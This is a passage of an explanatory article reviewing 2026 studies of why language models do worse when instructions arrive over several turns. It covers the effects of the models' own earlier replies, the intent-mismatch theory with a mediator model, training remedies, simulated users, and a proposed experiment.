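They also looked for the problem in 150 real conversations. A language model judged that 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies were worse because of something in an earlier reply. The most common type was "intent override", where a model continues with its earlier content or style despite a new instruction. For example, when a user asked Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, to reflect on some code, the model wrote another version of the code instead.

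Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge no longer flagged any of the cases they retested. This is evidence that conversation length wasn't the cause, but the perfect result is less impressive than it looks because removing the earlier replies left almost nothing to carry over.

Li and colleagues ran a larger test on split instructions. They replayed the same user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier answers with the word "Acknowledged", then had the model write a new final answer. This raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering about a seventh of the average loss from splitting the instructions. Repeating the placeholder to match the length of the original answers made no difference.

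The small average combines large changes in both directions. On the tasks scored as right or wrong, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these results would probably have changed on a rerun anyway, since repeating selected interventions didn't always give the same result. Removing the earlier answers raised scores by 0.223 for calling software tools but lowered them by 0.133 for code. It also lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average score by 0.149.

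*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports much larger benefits for GPT-5-mini, which gained 25.0 percentage points on maths and 57.9 on code from leaving out its earlier answers. But these figures exaggerate the benefit, because the test used the problems the model had most often failed when it saw the full conversation.

Deleting an answer is also different from treating it as an intervention. A user who says "make the second function faster" is referring to code that the model wrote, and deleting the code makes the request impossible to follow. The gain of 0.027 is therefore the net effect of removing both bad assumptions and useful work, so we can't use it to measure how much harm self-delusion does.

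### Guessing what the average user wants

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, give a different explanation. They argue that guessing early is rational, because training rewards helpful answers and often penalises evasive ones. When a request leaves something out, the model assumes what a typical user would want, and this suits some users badly. They divide a response into two parts:

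P(response | conversation) = sum over every intent of P(response | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The first factor is *task execution*, how well the model does a job once it knows what the job is. The second is *intent inference*. The formula is the posterior predictive again, with the whole conversation in place of a single request. Liu and colleagues argue that execution stays fairly stable in conversation and that the failures come from inference. In their view, a larger model would only fit the average user more closely, because scale can't supply information that the user left out. The formula assumes that the conversation affects the response only through the inferred intent. A model that copies a mistake from its own earlier code breaks that assumption.

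The researchers' solution is a *mediator*, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the assistant to answer. To guide the mediator, another model compares failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks and writes general rules. The researchers used five examples from each of four tasks to produce these rules, and tested the system on the rest.

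| Model | Full instruction | Split instruction | Split, with mediator | Drop from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 36% |

The mediator recovered more than half of the loss for each model. A memory system that stored facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem.

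In the original 15-model experiment, the models kept between 50.5% and 66.1% of their scores, so the relative drops ranged from 34% to about 50%. Liu and colleagues also claim that the drop was nearly constant, at about 60%, and that this reflects an idea of the average user that all the models share. But 60% is roughly the share of their scores that the models kept. The drops in Liu and colleagues' own results also vary, from 36% to 48%. Even a constant drop would be weak evidence that the models share an idea of the average user, since they all faced the same tasks and the same kind of simulated user.

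Missing information can explain a wrong first guess, but not a wrong answer after the user has revealed everything. The mediator illustrates this, because it succeeded with only the conversation and some general rules. One of those rules is to take details only from the user and ignore the AI's responses, which is close to what treating the answers as interventions would require.

Training can also close much of the gap, at least on maths. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first taught five models with 3 to 14 billion weights to wait or ask when information was missing. Each model then held a conversation in which the details arrived gradually, and training moved its probabilities for the final answer towards those it gave when it saw all the details in one message. This recovered 75–100% of the performance lost on maths problems. The method resembles counterfactual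 teaching, because the model's own earlier replies are in the conversation but the target answer doesn't depend on them.

Liu and colleagues' argument is stronger for requests like "fix this paragraph". Someone may want a date corrected but never say so, and then neither training nor a mediator can recover that detail from the conversation.

### Users who never object

The simulated users may have made the problem look worse than it is. As Liu and colleagues point out, these users don't correct a model's wrong assumptions but just continue with the next piece of information. When real people don't object, that is some evidence that the guess was right, as in the table where silence raises the probability of G from 0.682 to 0.803. Silence from a user who never objects isn't evidence, so a model that had correctly learned to treat real people's silence as evidence would be too confident in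 its guesses in the simulation.

Real people don't always correct mistakes either, as the earlier planning experiment showed. The lack of corrections also can't explain why GPT-4o scored lower after the user had restated everything, or why a model ignores an explicit new instruction. It probably accounts for part of the 39% drop, but these experiments don't show how much.

### Telling the explanations apart

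Ortega et al. and Douglas et al. both apply the theory of self-delusion to language models, but they tested it only on slot machines and simple games. The experiments with split instructions measured whether answers were right, not the probability the models assigned to each intent, so explaining their results by self-delusion is an inference. Li et al.'s replays come closest to a direct test, but they kept the users' messages the same when the model's answers changed, and real users might have replied differently.

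A better experiment would choose the model's first guess at random. Researchers could start many conversations with "fix this paragraph" and insert a grammar-only edit as the model's reply in half of them and a style rewrite in the rest. The user would then send an unrelated paragraph with the same request. In some conversations, the user would add that they hadn't read the first edit yet. The researchers would sample many replies to the second request and count how often the model corrected only the grammar.

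If the model assumes an average user, the inserted edit should make no difference. If it treats its own guess as evidence, grammar corrections should become more common after the grammar edit and less common after the rewrite, even when the user hasn't read either. If it is responding to the user's silence, this shift should appear only when the user has had a chance to object.

A model might also repeat the same kind of edit just to be consistent. To check for this, the researchers could have some users object to the first edit without saying what they wanted, which would make consistency a poor reason to repeat it. With the invented numbers, a model that interprets the objection correctly would give grammar a probability of 0.176, while one that still counts its own edit as evidence would give it 0.659.
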